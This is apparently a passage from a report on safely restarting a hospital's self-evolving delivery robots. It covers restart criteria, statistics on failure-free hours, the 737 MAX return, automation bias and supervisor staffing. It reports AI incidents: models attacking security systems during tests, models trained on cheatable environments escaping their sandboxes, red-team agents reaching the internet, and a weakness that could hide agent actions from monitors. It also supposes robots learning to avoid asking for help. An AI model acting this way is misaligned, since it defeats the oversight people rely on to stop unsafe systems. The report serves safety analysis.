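1. Staff can explain the cause, including why the fault appeared when it did and why some robots behaved normally.
2. They can reproduce the fault in the old version, and the same test no longer produces it in the repaired one.
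3. Every layer of the shutdown works with the repaired version, including the fleet command and the switch that freezes updates.
4. Someone with no stake in the restart has examined the original test results and agrees.
5. The hospital keeps its porters and borrowed staff until the whole fleet has returned, so that it can stop the robots again.

The second condition is the best protection against a repair that only seems to work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation its agents had been taking. Models taking the test could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and the newer Astra model tried in none. The test can therefore provoke the behaviour, but comparing two different models can't show which change removed it.

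Anthropic believed that flawed training tasks had contributed to incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that models could cheat in. In simulations, that model broke out of its closed test environment and attacked other systems. The same model did nothing as severe before this training. Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training was the only cause.

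How many clean tests staff need depends on how often the fault appeared before the repair. If it appeared in 56% of tests, an unrepaired robot would have only about a 4% chance of passing four in a row. If it appeared in only 2%, staff would need 149 clean results in a row for similar confidence. They should also keep the test to use on future versions. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and it has since added tests for it, including a security exercise with no legitimate solution.

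### Counting hours without a failure

A test for one known fault can't show whether the repaired robots have others, so staff also need to count the robots' hours in service. By the same rule as for clean tests, it takes about 30,000 failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that serious failures happen less than once in 10,000 hours. Twenty robots working 20 hours a day would take 75 days to reach that total, and all 200 would take 7.5 days.

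Both schedules expose patients and staff to the same number of robot-hours, but the faster one is riskier because more can go wrong before anyone reacts. Suppose the repair has failed and the robots have a serious failure every 1,000 robot-hours. If the first report takes two days to reach someone who can stop the trial, 200 robots will cause about eight more failures in that time, while 20 robots will probably cause one at most.

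The hospital could start slowly and speed up as evidence accumulates:

| Robots | Days | Total hours at the end | Failure rate ruled out | Porters needed for the other deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 6,000 | Above 1 in 2,000 hours | 135 |
| 60 | 10 | 18,000 | Above 1 in 6,000 hours | 105 |
| 200 | 3 | 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 hours | None, but they stay on call |

This cautious return takes 28 days. With only 60 porters, the hospital would miss 3,000 deliveries a day in the first stage and 1,800 in the second, which is another reason to have reserve staff.

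The hours count only if the robots do their real work and updates stay frozen throughout. A good fleet can also fail the trial by bad luck. Even if serious failures happen only once in 100,000 hours, the trial has a 26% chance of at least one. Staff should investigate any such failure. If they find no new fault, they could extend the trial to about 47,000 hours, which supports the same conclusion with one failure.

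The target of one serious failure in 10,000 hours is less strict than it sounds, because the full fleet works 4,000 hours a day and could have one every two and a half days and still meet it. That may be acceptable if "serious" includes near misses, but not if it means injuries. To show that the fleet injures fewer than one person a year, the hospital would need about 4.4 million hours without an injury, or three years of work by all 200 robots. No trial can provide that many hours, so a record without injuries can't replace an explanation of the cause.

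### How an aircraft and two AI companies restarted

After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the type for 20 months. According to FAA (2020), more than 40 staff worked full time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours. The agency itself made all the findings on whether the new design met its rules and delegated none to Boeing. It also commissioned a board of experts who had not been involved in the original approval.

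The FAA listed seven problems and matched each to a correction. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor had caused the flight software to push the nose down repeatedly. The new software compares two sensors, acts only once each time they detect a steep angle, and leaves the pilots enough control to recover. The review also found problems that the crash investigations had not identified, including wiring that broke the separation rules.

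The Boeing 737 MAX returned to service in stages. FAA (2021) explains that the agency had to approve each US airline's revised pilot training and inspect newly built aircraft individually. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* adds that every aircraft needed a sensor test and a readiness flight. The FAA refused to set a date for the return, but it didn't wait for Ethiopian investigators to finish their report on the second crash. The long review also missed a separate fault in a backup power unit. Less than five months after the grounding ended, Boeing advised airlines to withdraw some of the aircraft because of it.

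The AI companies moved much faster and decided for themselves when to resume. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then reviewed each workload before letting it restart. It resumed its largest training run on 28 August. The extra monitoring now uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

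OpenAI's September pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. The company announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws the agents had used. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a new approach that keeps training offline.

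These tests were demanding, but OpenAI designed them and judged the results. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed other weaknesses they had found in an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

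Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer while it built a new monitor. By 31 August it had resumed most of this training, but some environments remained paused until someone could review them by hand. Anthropic was also planning an independent review, with METR, of its incidents, but it resumed training without waiting for the results.

Some of the difference in speed is reasonable, since a paused training run carries no passengers. But each AI company stood to lose from a longer pause and also decided when the pause could end. A hospital with a growing backlog would have the same conflict of interest. It can't wait 20 months, in which the fleet would normally make about 3.7 million deliveries. It could instead arrange in advance for engineers from another hospital group to examine the evidence within a week. The health ministry could require their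 agreement before restoring a suspended permit, using the kind of power that California used against Cruise.

### Measuring whether supervisors catch mistakes

Watching the returning robots more closely helps only if the people supervising them notice their mistakes. Supervisors may miss mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when there are good reasons to doubt it.

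In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays, using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
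| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

Training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six cases with advice from a language model. Those who received correct advice scored 84.9% on average, while those who received wrong advice in three of the cases scored 73.3%. Neither experiment involved robots, and approving a software update is a different task from reading an X-ray.

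People can also trust a machine too little. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override that output and bring the system to a safe stop. The article mentions automation bias, but only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. It sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch and no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. For the delivery fleet, the 2026 amendment makes even these duties depend on what the European Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation.

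The hospital can measure how often its supervisors catch dangerous requests by planting fake ones. If each robot asks for help twice an hour, the fleet makes 8,000 requests a day. Each month, someone outside the supervising team could add 60 fake requests to do something dangerous, such as squeezing past a patient on crutches. Approving one would not move any robot. If supervisors reject 54 of the 60, they catch 90% of the fakes, and their true catch rate is probably between 80% and 95%.

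This figure shows how much protection the supervisors add. Suppose an automatic check lets through one in ten dangerous proposals. If supervisors catch 90% of those, 1% of all dangerous proposals get through. If they catch only 20%, as the inexperienced radiologists did, 8% get through.

### How many robots one person can supervise

If each robot needs help twice an hour for three minutes each time, it takes up six minutes of a supervisor's time per hour, so ten robots fully occupy one person. In practice the limit is lower, because requests arrive at random and robots have to wait when several need help at once. The table is based on the assumptions that requests vary widely in length and that a waiting robot makes no new ones.

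| Robots per supervisor | Share of the supervisor's time needed | Average wait for help | Supervisors on duty for 200 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1.6 minutes | 40 |
| 8 | 80% | 3.8 minutes | 25 |
| 10 | 100% | 6.1 minutes | 20 |
| 15 | 150% | 16 minutes | 14 |

A supervisor with ten robots is too busy answering requests to notice a robot that should have asked for help and didn't, so eight is a more sensible maximum. If the 25 supervisors shared all the requests instead of each watching eight robots, the average wait would fall below ten seconds. But sharing doesn't help much when many robots need help at once. If a power cut made all 200 ask together, the last would wait more than 20 minutes.

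For this reason, no robot should depend on a quick answer to stay safe. The FAA applied the same principle to the 737 MAX. It required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a special procedure after a foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. A robot should reach a safe state before it asks for help and stay there until someone answers.

### What people should approve

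Having supervisors approve every action gives people the most control in theory. If each delivery involves ten actions and a supervisor spends 15 seconds on each action, the fleet would need 250 hours of supervision a day, or about 31 eight-hour shifts, and each supervisor would make 1,920 decisions per shift. Nearly all the proposed actions would be harmless, so supervisors would soon be tempted to approve them without looking. This method suits a few robots in the first days of a return, or rare and dangerous actions such as entering an operating area.

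If supervisors approve only updates, they make one decision a night, based on the update log and the test results. This won't help a robot that meets an unfamiliar obstacle during the day, but it addresses the problem specific to self-evolving robots, and it takes little enough work to continue permanently.

Under supervision by exception, the robots work alone and call a person when they are unsure. This saves staff time but relies on the robots to recognise their own difficulties. A fleet that learns from delivery times might learn to ask for help less often, since every request causes a delay. The rules for when a robot must ask should therefore be among the update settings that only people can change. Staff could also review a random 1% of trips, or 60 a day, to look for moments when a robot should have asked.

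It is probably best to approve every update to the returning fleet and supervise the robots by exception. Supervisors would approve individual actions only in the first stage. The hospital should relax that rule only if supervisors catch enough of the planted errors and the robots ask for help when they should.

### When the robots should not come back

The hospital should withdraw the fleet permanently if staff can't explain a serious fault by a deadline they set beforehand, or if the same fault returns after a repair that passed every test. It should also do so if nobody can make the shutdown reliable, or if the maker won't let an outsider examine the evidence. More hours without a failure would not remove the doubt in any of these cases.

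Supervision can also become so expensive that the robots are no longer worth keeping. Having 25 supervisors for 20 hours a day takes about 63 eight-hour shifts, compared with the 150 porters who could make all the deliveries by hand. If the robots needed help four times an hour instead of twice, the hospital would need 125 supervisor shifts. The fleet would save only 25 shifts a day, and the hospital would still have to pay for the robots, their repairs and the testing.

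If the fault lies in how the fleet learns and the baseline is sound, the hospital could switch off self-evolution permanently instead of withdrawing the robots, and keep them running on the frozen baseline. That may be enough for linen and meal deliveries.
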